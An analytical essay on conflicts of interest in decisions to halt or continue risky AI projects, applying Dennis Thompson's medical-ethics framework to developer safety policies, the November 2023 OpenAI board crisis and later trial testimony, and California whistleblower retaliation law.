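# Conflicts of interest in decisions to halt or continue risky AI projects

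## What a conflict of interest is and when it changes a halt decision

Companies that build advanced AI systems repeatedly have to decide whether to start a training run, let staff use the finished model, or sell it. Some of these decisions put outsiders at risk, because a model that can repair software can also help somebody break into it. Most of the people who decide own shares in the company or answer to people who do. Those who object often have a personal stake too, such as a job at a rival or an old quarrel with the management. So when someone on either side says that a project is safe or has to stop, everyone else has to judge how much to trust that claim. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades under the name of conflict of interest, and most of what its ethicists worked out also applies to AI.

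### The decision and who takes it

A halt decision is a decision to stop, pause, delay or withhold the training, testing or release of an AI system, or to let it continue. Letting it continue counts because whoever approves a project has the same shares and career at stake as whoever might have stopped it.

A company can halt at several points. It can stop training, the long computation that produces a model. It can finish the model but keep its own employees from using it in the company's systems. It can call off a test, which is sometimes the risky part. For example, to find out whether a model can hack, testers have to give it tools and something to attack. Or the company can train, use and test the model but not release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follows roughly this order, with separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

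Not every body with a say has had it at every point. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. As OpenAI explained at the time, the board dealt with deployment and not with the earlier question of whether to train such a model at all. (The arrangement also gave a formal vote on safety to a company with a great deal of money in the outcome.)

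OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of who decides. It covers models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for that level.

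Some of this may already be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the framework after a model called Astra came near the Critical level for hacking. She also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead, which shows that a company can spend resources on safety without stopping anything.

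These rules explicitly allow for competition. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays stricter than the rival. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar provision in its policy, but adds a check. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, when Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with power to elect directors. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4.) "The others are doing it anyway" can be a sound argument about risk, but it is also the argument that a person with shares in the company would most like to hear. Ethicists developed the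 concept of a conflict of interest for this kind of situation.

### Primary and secondary interests

The standard analysis of conflicts of interest comes from *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article for doctors by the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of conditions" in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as the welfare of a patient or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is something else the professional might gain from the decision, typically money.

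Thompson (2009) writes in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that secondary interests are mostly legitimate and even desirable, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. A surgeon may want a good fee, for example, but she must not perform an unnecessary operation to earn it.

The word "conflict" misleads people because it sounds like a charge of misconduct. On Thompson's account, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anybody. If that interest does prevail, he argues, the result is a different kind of offence, such as negligence or dishonesty. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted nearly the same definition, and its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, from the National Academies, describes the finding of a conflict as "a judgment about the situation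 and not about the professional". A judge whose brother is suing somebody steps aside from the case, and people can want her to do so without believing that she is corrupt. Withdrawing a person with a conflict from a particular decision in this way is called recusal.

Thompson puts it this way because outsiders can almost never establish what motivated a person. A serious attempt would be intrusive, and the person may not know either. The committee thinks the motives behind an institution's decisions are even harder to determine. A rule that required proof of a bad motive would hardly ever apply.

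Applying the medical definition to AI requires first deciding which duty is primary. Everyone agrees that a doctor's first duty is to the patient. But the director of an ordinary company has a duty to the company and its shareholders, so profit is not obviously secondary for him. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors have two duties, because they must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Institute of Medicine committee would call a clash between these duties a conflict of obligation. Either duty could be considered primary, and recusal does not help because any replacement would face the same clash. By contrast, if a director's private shareholding sways her, she has a conflict of interest in the medical sense, because she has no duty to increase its value. The two conflicts are hard to tell apart in practice because the same launch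 raises both the company's revenue and the value of her shares, so she can cite the revenue even when her shares are influencing her.

It seems reasonable to treat the safety of people outside the company as the primary interest in halt decisions, if only because developers have said so themselves. OpenAI's framework commits the company not to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and makes no exception for models that would earn a lot of money.

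Conflicts also vary in degree. According to Thompson, undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, as the relationship behind it becomes longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. The conflict is more serious when more is at stake, when the consequences spread further, and when fewer people can hold the decision-maker accountable. A chief executive with a large shareholding who decides whether to release a frontier model has a serious conflict by nearly all of these criteria. Review by others reduces the problem, but Thompson insists that the reviewers be "genuinely independent and effective". A board committee might meet that standard, depending on what its members own, but an advisory group whose members the chief executive appoints every year does not clearly do so.

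### Who wants what

Financial exposure is the money a person or organisation stands to gain or lose from a halt decision. For employees of AI developers, it mostly takes the form of shares, which employees of a private company can sell only when the company arranges a sale or goes public. A pause shortly before such a sale can therefore cost a researcher more than several years' salary. Fear of losing shares can also keep people quiet. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the company's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised it.

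Investors can influence halt decisions more directly. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that back a start-up normally insist on board seats, which give them influence over the hiring and firing of senior managers. A chief executive who halts projects too often would then answer to people who lose money each time. Some investors are also suppliers. A technology company that owns part of an AI developer and rents computing power to it earns money from every training run, so a cancelled run costs the company revenue as well as reducing the value of its investment.

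Careers, reputations and grudges can also create conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine committee counts professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends among secondary interests, and says that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more. Saunders goes further than most and thinks that people who have put years into building something and making it safe, including the safety team, cannot be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong.

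Others define conflicts of interest much more narrowly. Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that a researcher's training, job and personal fascination with a subject come with being a scientist and are not conflicts. Their argument is persuasive for AI. Someone who has studied the technology for ten years and concluded that it is dangerous holds an opinion, and if firm opinions counted as conflicts, no informed person would be left to ask. A workable test is whether the person would gain from an answer even if it were false. The expert's worry alone doesn't meet that test. But someone who wants revenge on a former boss could gain from a false answer, and so could the head of an institute whose funding depends on the danger looking real.

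These last two examples push towards halting, and there are many others. A rival developer and its investors gain time from any delay. An official in a dispute with a company may use a safety restriction to punish it. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* notes that avoiding harm can itself be a benefit. An executive who would be blamed for an accident but not for a lost sale has this kind of reason to halt, even where the public would be better off with the product. A developer whose new model is late or not very good can also call the delay a safety pause to look responsible. The safety claim would then be a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one.

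Strictly speaking, the rival in this list has an interest but not a conflict of interest. For Bero and Grundy, a conflict exists only if others rely on the person's decisions, and nobody relies on a company to look after its competitor's customers. The rival would have a conflict if it advised a government on whether the launch should go ahead. The distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to believe the rival.

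### When the conflict changes the answer

Suppose a firm can launch a model now and earn $10 billion, all of which it keeps. (The figures are illustrative.) If the model causes an accident, society loses $200 billion. The firm bears at most $50 billion of that, since courts and customers cannot take more than it has. If the firm halts, it earns nothing and there is no accident.

Let *p* be the chance of an accident. Launching is worth it for society if the gain exceeds the expected loss, or 10 > 200*p*, which means *p* is below 10/200 = 5%. The firm's own loss would be 50, so launching is worth it for the firm if 10 > 50*p*, or *p* is below 10/50 = 20%. A competitor who profits from the delay wants a halt at any *p*, including zero.

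| Chance of accident | Society's expected loss | Firm's expected loss | Society should | Firm wants to | Competitor wants the firm to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | launch | launch | halt |
| 10% | $20 billion | $5 billion | halt | launch | halt |
| 30% | $60 billion | $15 billion | halt | halt | halt |

The firm has a conflict of interest in all three rows, but the conflict changes its answer only between 5% and 20%. Below 5%, an impartial judge would also launch, and above 20%, the firm halts to protect itself. The competitor's interest leads it to the wrong answer only below 5%. In the middle row, the competitor reaches the right answer without considering *p*, while the firm gets it wrong despite an honest calculation.

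The width of the range depends on how much of the loss the firm would bear. If the firm could lose only $20 billion, it would launch at up to a 50% chance of disaster, and if it could lose no more than the $10 billion it earns, no probability short of certainty would give it a financial reason to stop. Self-interest can also make the firm too cautious. Suppose the launch brings the public another $50 billion of benefits that the firm cannot charge for. Society's threshold then rises to 60/200 = 30%, while the firm's stays at 20%, so the firm halts a project that it ought to continue when the chance of disaster is between 20% and 30%.

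All of this assumes that everyone agrees on *p*, but in AI they don't. The Institute of Medicine committee notes that secondary interests can influence people without their awareness, and this would most naturally happen when they estimate *p*. A firm that has convinced itself that the probability is half its true value will launch even when the true value is as high as 40%. Saunders notes that physicists could calculate before the first atomic bomb test that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, but he expects nothing so rigorous for AI. If honest experts put the risk anywhere from 2% to 30%, a decision-maker who owns shares can choose a low figure without lying, and a rival can choose a high one.

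### Bad motives and true claims

Rejecting a claim because the person making it stands to profit is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the grounds for it. Suppose engineers at a rival company report that a developer's model can break out of the closed environment in which the developer tests it. They would love to see the launch slip by six months, but their company's sales have no bearing on whether the model gets out when a third party repeats the test. Accepting a claim because its source seems admirable is the same mistake. A researcher who gives up her job to warn the public has shown that she believes the warning, but she may still be mistaken.

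The safety claim needs its own merits review to determine whether it is true and serious enough to justify a halt, regardless of who made it. A separate conduct review covers how the people in the dispute behaved and why.

Thompson gives a reason to examine decision-makers' interests as well as the evidence: most people affected by a decision can't judge it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. He is replying to doctors who want to be judged on their decisions, not their finances. The committee adds that many decisions are close calls, and whether people accept them may depend on whether they trust whoever made them. Both points apply to AI with some force. The model is unreleased, the test results sit on the company's servers, and the people who understand them work there. The public is often told only that internal testing found the risk acceptable.

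A statement like "it is safe" is testimony when the listener can't check it and must rely on the speaker's word. Checkable evidence is something that even a person who distrusts the speaker can verify, such as a test that outsiders can rerun or a document that anyone can read. Once somebody has actually checked such evidence, the speaker's motive is irrelevant. Motive does matter for testimony, because a person who would say "it is safe" whatever the facts gives the listener no information by saying it. In less extreme cases, how much to discount the testimony depends on how likely the speaker was to say the same thing if it were false.

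Saunders ranks the kinds of argument a developer might offer for a system's safety, from mathematical proof at the top, through safety cases that the scientific community broadly accepts, down to arguments that no independent party has examined and, at the bottom, "vibes". Most real claims fall somewhere between proof and vibes. He means to rank the arguments by strength, but the speaker's interests also tend to matter more further down the list, because a proof can be checked without knowing who paid for it and weaker arguments depend more on trust.

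His own essay contains both sorts of claim. He objects that the chief executive remained the main decision-maker on whether a system was safe enough to deploy, and that the Safety Advisory Group could only advise. Readers can check this against the framework OpenAI published in 2025, and it is accurate. He also recalls that while OpenAI was drafting the original framework, a senior executive asked him something like whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system at the Critical level. Readers have only his word for this, and it is fair to consider that he resigned because he had lost confidence in the company's leadership. But he credits OpenAI with then making the commitment he and others had argued for, which he would probably have left out if he were writing for revenge.

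## OpenAI, November 2023: the board removes its chief executive and reverses itself

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and by 22 November he had the job back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. The law firm that later investigated said the board had dismissed him because it no longer trusted him. Many outsiders had instead seen a dispute about safety, with cautious directors trying to slow the company down.

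A chief executive makes many of a company's decisions to halt or continue projects, and a board that might want to overrule him depends on what he tells it. Firing him therefore bears on those decisions, although it isn't a halt decision itself. OpenAI had also taken unusual steps to limit the financial interests of the people with final authority, so the episode gives some idea of whether that works.

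### A board without shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. Its leaders soon realised how expensive the computing power would be, and in 2019 they added a for-profit company that could raise money from investors and give employees a stake. According to Fan and Nguyen, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The directors had a duty to the mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits humanity, and OpenAI stated publicly that its investors were not the main beneficiaries.

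The independent directors held no equity. Altman had only a small indirect interest, through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Microsoft, whose investment Fortune (2024) put at $13 billion, had no seat on the board. Its licences would not cover AGI, and the board had the power to declare that OpenAI had achieved it. A few directors without shares could therefore cost investors a great deal of money.

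Most of the people with the final say at OpenAI had no financial stake in the company, which removed the most obvious of what Thompson, writing about doctors, calls secondary interests. But the people the board needed to run the company had stakes worth a lot of money, and the investors who paid for the computers also had a financial interest.

Three of the nine directors left during 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman left to avoid conflicts of interest, because companies his firm had backed might be using OpenAI's software. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president and board chair Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without warning. The departures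 had reduced that majority from five votes to four, and Altman had four opponents on the board.

### From Friday to Wednesday

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' report of his testimony in 2026. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that the independent directors had asked him for evidence and that he had sent them a 52-page memo, built largely from screenshots that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given him. He wrote on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

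On Friday 17 November, around noon in San Francisco, the board told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed and announced it publicly within minutes. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned as president the same day.

By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. The directors discussed it and agreed in principle to resign, but let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, turned down talks about a possible merger with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Altman texted Murati while he was out of the job to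 ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied that they were very bad.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever changed sides that day. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply" regretted his part and was threatening to quit as well. OpenAI announced an agreement late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned on Wednesday without board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers.

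Sutskever recalled that, when the board met the executives after the dismissal, the executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. OpenAI's rules did put the mission above the survival of the business, though the remark is startling from a company director. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that the situation at the time was definitely not one of them.

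### The directors' reasons

In its statement on the Friday, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said this hindered its work. It gave no example. Some weeks later, Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (Fortune, 2023).

On a podcast in May 2024, former director Helen Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT or disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had described his behaviour to the board as psychological abuse. In her testimony for the 2026 trial, according to a live blog by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she said that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on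 Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She testified that the board fired Altman for a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act.

The OpenAI Startup Fund comes closest to a textbook conflict of interest. OpenAI set it up in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, but the money came from outside investors, including Microsoft, and Altman legally controlled the fund. By 2023 it had $175 million in commitments and held assets worth $325 million, according to Fan and Nguyen. They also cite a report that the arrangement was meant to be temporary, and that Altman had not invested in the fund and had no financial interest in it.

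If that is right, Altman could truthfully say he did not profit from the fund. But he still had the final say over which start-ups got the money, and some of them presumably did better the sooner OpenAI released a new model. The other directors could not weigh this if they did not know about it. As the legal owner, he might also have kept control of the fund after the board fired him. None of this shows that the fund influenced any release, and Toner's complaint was about the concealment.

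Toner's own dispute with Altman was over *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she and two co-authors published in October 2023. It criticised OpenAI over safety and ethical problems with the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and treated Anthropic more favourably. Altman reportedly complained to her that the paper could cause trouble while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. His complaint has some force, since few companies would be happy to see a director publicly praise a competitor. Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate". He testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and had at some point supported her leaving. A few weeks later he and Toner voted together to remove Altman.

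So Toner's seat was at risk, and if she knew it, she had a personal reason to want Altman gone. But the minutes and emails would show whether OpenAI's board knew about the Startup Fund, regardless of how she felt about Altman.

### What each party stood to gain or lose

The most pressing matter for employees was a share sale. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. At that valuation, a hypothetical employee with 0.01% of the company would have had $8.6 million on paper. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

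Thrive, Microsoft and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global wanted him reinstated. Much of Microsoft's investment took the form of cloud computing, and it stood to receive up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recouped a set amount. Microsoft's share price fell on the news. By offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, Microsoft protected itself whether or not he returned, because if they had accepted, it would have had the people who built the models without a nonprofit board above them. Microsoft was also mediating, despite its own stake in the outcome.

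Altman had less at stake in OpenAI's share price than almost any founder in his position, but he had many other business interests. In the months before his removal, he was trying to raise billions from Middle Eastern state funds for an AI chip company and talking to the Japanese investor SoftBank about a hardware device. Sutskever and his allies objected that he was using OpenAI's name to advance these ventures. Someone who hopes to sell chips for training AI models has a reason to want more and bigger training runs, even if he owns no shares in the company that runs them.

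Sutskever had a personal interest both in removing Altman and in reversing the removal. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, which gave him a grievance, but Sutskever also owned a lot of OpenAI. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he is one of its largest known individual shareholders, and Brockman acknowledged at the trial that his own shares are worth around $30 billion at 2026 values. Of the four who voted for the removal, only Sutskever is known to have had such a stake, and he was the one who publicly recanted. His equity may have influenced his reversal, but when Elon Musk's lawyer asked him in the deposition whether he had worried about losing it, he said that he had not. His own lawyer then instructed him not to reveal what he had thought it was worth.

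Fan and Nguyen argue that the independent directors were less independent than they appeared. D'Angelo was building Poe, an AI chatbot platform that Fan and Nguyen consider a competitor to OpenAI, though he has described OpenAI as a collaborator. Of the three independent directors, he had the clearest commercial interest, and he was the only one to keep his seat.

Their case against Toner and McCauley rests on the two women's beliefs and acquaintances. Both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes catastrophic risks from AI very seriously, and both sat on the advisory board of a research centre on AI governance. The financial link is Open Philanthropy, a funder that had paid $55 million to establish Toner's centre at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board before Toner, and he is married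 to Daniela Amodei, who works at Anthropic with her brother Dario. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about most of these connections at his deposition.

This long chain of connections does not establish that either woman would have earned anything from Altman's removal. Most of it shows that they shared opinions with people at Anthropic, which is not a conflict of interest by Bero and Grundy's standard. The merger talks with Anthropic are the strongest evidence for the theory, but a board that had just removed its chief executive and was about to lose its staff had enough other reasons to contact another developer.

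Murati's possible conflict of interest gets less attention. She supplied the evidence against Altman, and the board gave her his job when it acted on that evidence. She does not seem to have schemed for the job, since within two days she was working to bring him back, but a careful board would have checked her screenshots with somebody else.

### The staff letter

Employees sent their letter to the board on Monday. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of 700 employees signed it, with later counts as high as 745 of 770, or about 97%. The signatories told the directors they were not competent to oversee OpenAI, and added that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They also rejected the suggestion that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

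The signatures are weaker evidence that the board was wrong than their number suggests. An employee might have signed out of loyalty to Altman, because the share sale was about to collapse, or because the board really had blundered, and the signature would look the same in each case. Some may also have signed out of fear, as Toner said later that many employees were afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. Each signature also gave the remaining employees more reason to sign. Once most of the staff had promised to leave, anyone who stayed would be working at an empty company with worthless shares, so the last few hundred signatures are much weaker evidence about the board's decision than the first few.

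The near-unanimity makes the problem worse. If half the staff had signed, one could have checked whether employees with large holdings signed more often than new arrivals who owned little. Because 97% signed, too few people declined for that comparison to be useful.

The signatures are weak evidence of what people thought of Altman's dismissal or why they wanted him back. Murati signed although her screenshots had helped to bring Altman down, and Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss him. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who criticised OpenAI's safety record at the 2026 trial, told the jury that she had supported Altman's return only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She made a reasonable judgement about risk, but it led her to take the same side as the people who were expecting a payout.

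### The WilmerHale review

Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal. On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events around the removal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the investigation on 8 March 2024.

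According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to his firing. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of worries about the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. The firm also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning the people it depended on and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

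The lawyers' findings did not fully vindicate either side. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (quoted in OODAloop, 2024). The lawyers also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately recounted its decision and its reasons. This could mean that Altman had not been candid, or only that the directors sincerely believed he had not been, and the summary contains no finding on whether they were right. The phrase "did not mandate removal" is also compatible with removal having been a sensible choice.

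The committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board that existed only because of the agreement to bring Altman back. If the lawyers had found that he should be removed, the new directors would have faced the same crisis that had forced out their predecessors. D'Angelo had an interest in the opposite finding, because he had voted for the removal. The law firm came from outside OpenAI, but OpenAI was its client, and the committee decided what to make public. Thompson calls for genuinely independent reviewers, and this review only partly met that standard.

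OpenAI did not publish the full findings, the documents or the interviews. OODAloop says the lawyers submitted a report, but Altman later recalled that the incoming directors were briefed orally, which another person involved has disputed. Outsiders therefore have to take the main conclusion on trust. Toner's account lends it some credibility, because she had no reason to help Altman and had said much the same thing about safety three months earlier.

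Along with the summary, the board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. It did not say in the announcement what the policy required of directors or executives with outside investments. Altman rejoined the board the same day, and by the beginning of April he had given up control of the Startup Fund. The board later formed the Safety and Security Committee, which now has authority over releases.

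The lawyers reviewed conduct, asking what the directors had believed and how the directors and Altman had behaved. Nothing in the summary suggests that they examined whether any OpenAI model was dangerous. The directors had not claimed that one was, but Toner did make factual claims about safety procedures. With 30,000 documents, the firm was in a good position to check whether Altman had described the company's safety processes to the board correctly, but the summary does not mention the matter.

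Saying that the firing was "not about safety" also obscures the connection between trust and safety. A board can be content with every product on the market and still worry that it would not hear about a dangerous one. Because directors cannot stop something they don't know about, such distrust is a safety problem even when no particular model is at issue.

### What the sworn testimony added

More evidence came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose and enriched themselves. According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he sought remedies including up to $150 billion for the nonprofit and the removal of both men from their posts. OpenAI argued that he was trying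 to damage a competitor. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had earlier sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company.

Musk plainly had a lot to gain from his lawsuit. A win could have disrupted OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public later in the year, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). But the lawsuit also forced people to answer questions under oath.

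The testimony about trust agreed with the WilmerHale summary and added some details it had left out. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that Murati said Altman was at times deceptive and would tell one person one thing and somebody else "completely the opposite". McCauley described a culture of lying. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times when he had not, but he believed he was trustworthy.

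The witnesses had competing interests by then. Murati runs an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever co-founded another, Safe Superintelligence, which Calcalist reports was valued at $32 billion. Both might benefit if OpenAI did badly, although Sutskever would also lose money on his OpenAI shares. But their testimony matches the screenshots and complaints from 2023, before either company existed.

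The testimony on safety procedures is harder to reconcile with the summary. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati testified that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, and that he was not telling the truth. This seems to be the episode in Sutskever's memo under a heading about lying to Murati. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and the lawyer involved was Jason Kwon. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was another red flag that led to the firing. So the directors did have complaints about safety procedures before them, as examples of Altman's dishonesty.

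These examples were poorly checked. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board in the end, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Other accusations in the memo also came from Murati alone, including one about Brockman's previous job, and it had not occurred to Sutskever to ask Brockman. He said he had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale had also faulted the directors for rushing.

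The trial did not resolve any of this. The newsletter Sources reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said beforehand that part of the case was whether the jury would find the witnesses credible. She also ruled that the danger AI might pose to humanity's survival was outside the trial's scope. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. This ended a $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not address whether Altman had misled his board. The safety board's records and Kwon's messages could settle the question about GPT-4 Turbo without anyone having to decide whether Murati or Altman is more honest.

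## Google, Figure AI and xAI: three retaliation lawsuits and how a court tests motive

Unlike OpenAI's directors, who could dismiss a chief executive they distrusted, an engineer who distrusts a project usually can't stop it, and the managers she complains to can dismiss her. If they do and she sues, a court has to decide why they dismissed her. Thompson thought outsiders could almost never establish a person's motives, and employment lawyers have struggled with the same difficulty for decades. Legislators have dealt with it partly by changing who has to prove what.

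Three lawsuits accuse AI companies of dismissing employees in retaliation, meaning as punishment for raising a concern. Satrajit Chatterjee sued Google in 2022 after a dispute over a paper on chip design. Robert Gruendel sued Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, in 2025. Devin Kim sued Elon Musk's xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026. No court appears to have decided why any of the three men lost his job, so most of what follows about the dismissals is what each side claims.

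### How the test works

California's main rules for whistleblowers are in two sections of its Labor Code. *California Labor Code § 1102.5* covers employees who report to a government agency, to somebody with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a breach of a statute or regulation, but she can be mistaken. The section sets no condition on her motives, so an employee who reports her boss's fraud because she hates him has the same protection as one who acts from conscience.

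The hard part for AI staff is connecting their warning to a breach of the law, because building a dangerous system is not in itself illegal. A researcher who tells her manager that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon has reported a danger, but section 1102.5 may not help her unless she can connect that danger to some law. This is probably why plaintiffs tend to present their safety warnings as warnings about fraud or discrimination.

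The employee must also show that the employer took an adverse action against her, such as dismissing or demoting her. The two sides rarely dispute this, but they disagree about whether her report had anything to do with it.

The leading California case on this link concerns Wallen Lawson, who stocked PPG's paint products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor, Clarence Moore, told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of evaluating Lawson. Meanwhile, Lawson kept missing his sales targets, and PPG had put him on an improvement plan. Some months later, Moore and his boss recommended dismissing Lawson, and PPG did.

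So PPG had both a believable reason and a believable bad motive. The federal trial court applied a three-step test from a 1973 discrimination case, *McDonnell Douglas*. The employee presents an initial case, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. Lawson did not convince the court that it was, and he lost before trial.

Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that *McDonnell Douglas* was the wrong test. Under it, a court assumes that the employer had a single true reason and tries to find it, but managers often have several. The right test, which lawyers call the contributing-factor test, is in *California Labor Code § 1102.6*. The employee has to show that retaliation more likely than not contributed to the decision, which she can do even if the employer's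 stated reason was genuine. The employer must then meet a higher standard of proof, showing by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision for "legitimate, independent reasons" if she had kept quiet.

According to a ruling quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense*, the employer has to show that the dismissal "would have occurred" anyway, not just that it could have justified the dismissal.

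Suppose a company is laying off the ten engineers with the weakest reviews, and a manager annoyed by a safety memo adds its author, who ranks eleventh from the bottom. The memo contributed to her dismissal, and the company will find it very hard to prove that she would have been laid off anyway. If she had ranked third from the bottom, the company would probably win, even if the manager resented the memo just as much. The court has to work out what would have happened without the memo, which doesn't require measuring the manager's resentment. A ranking made before she wrote the memo is good evidence.

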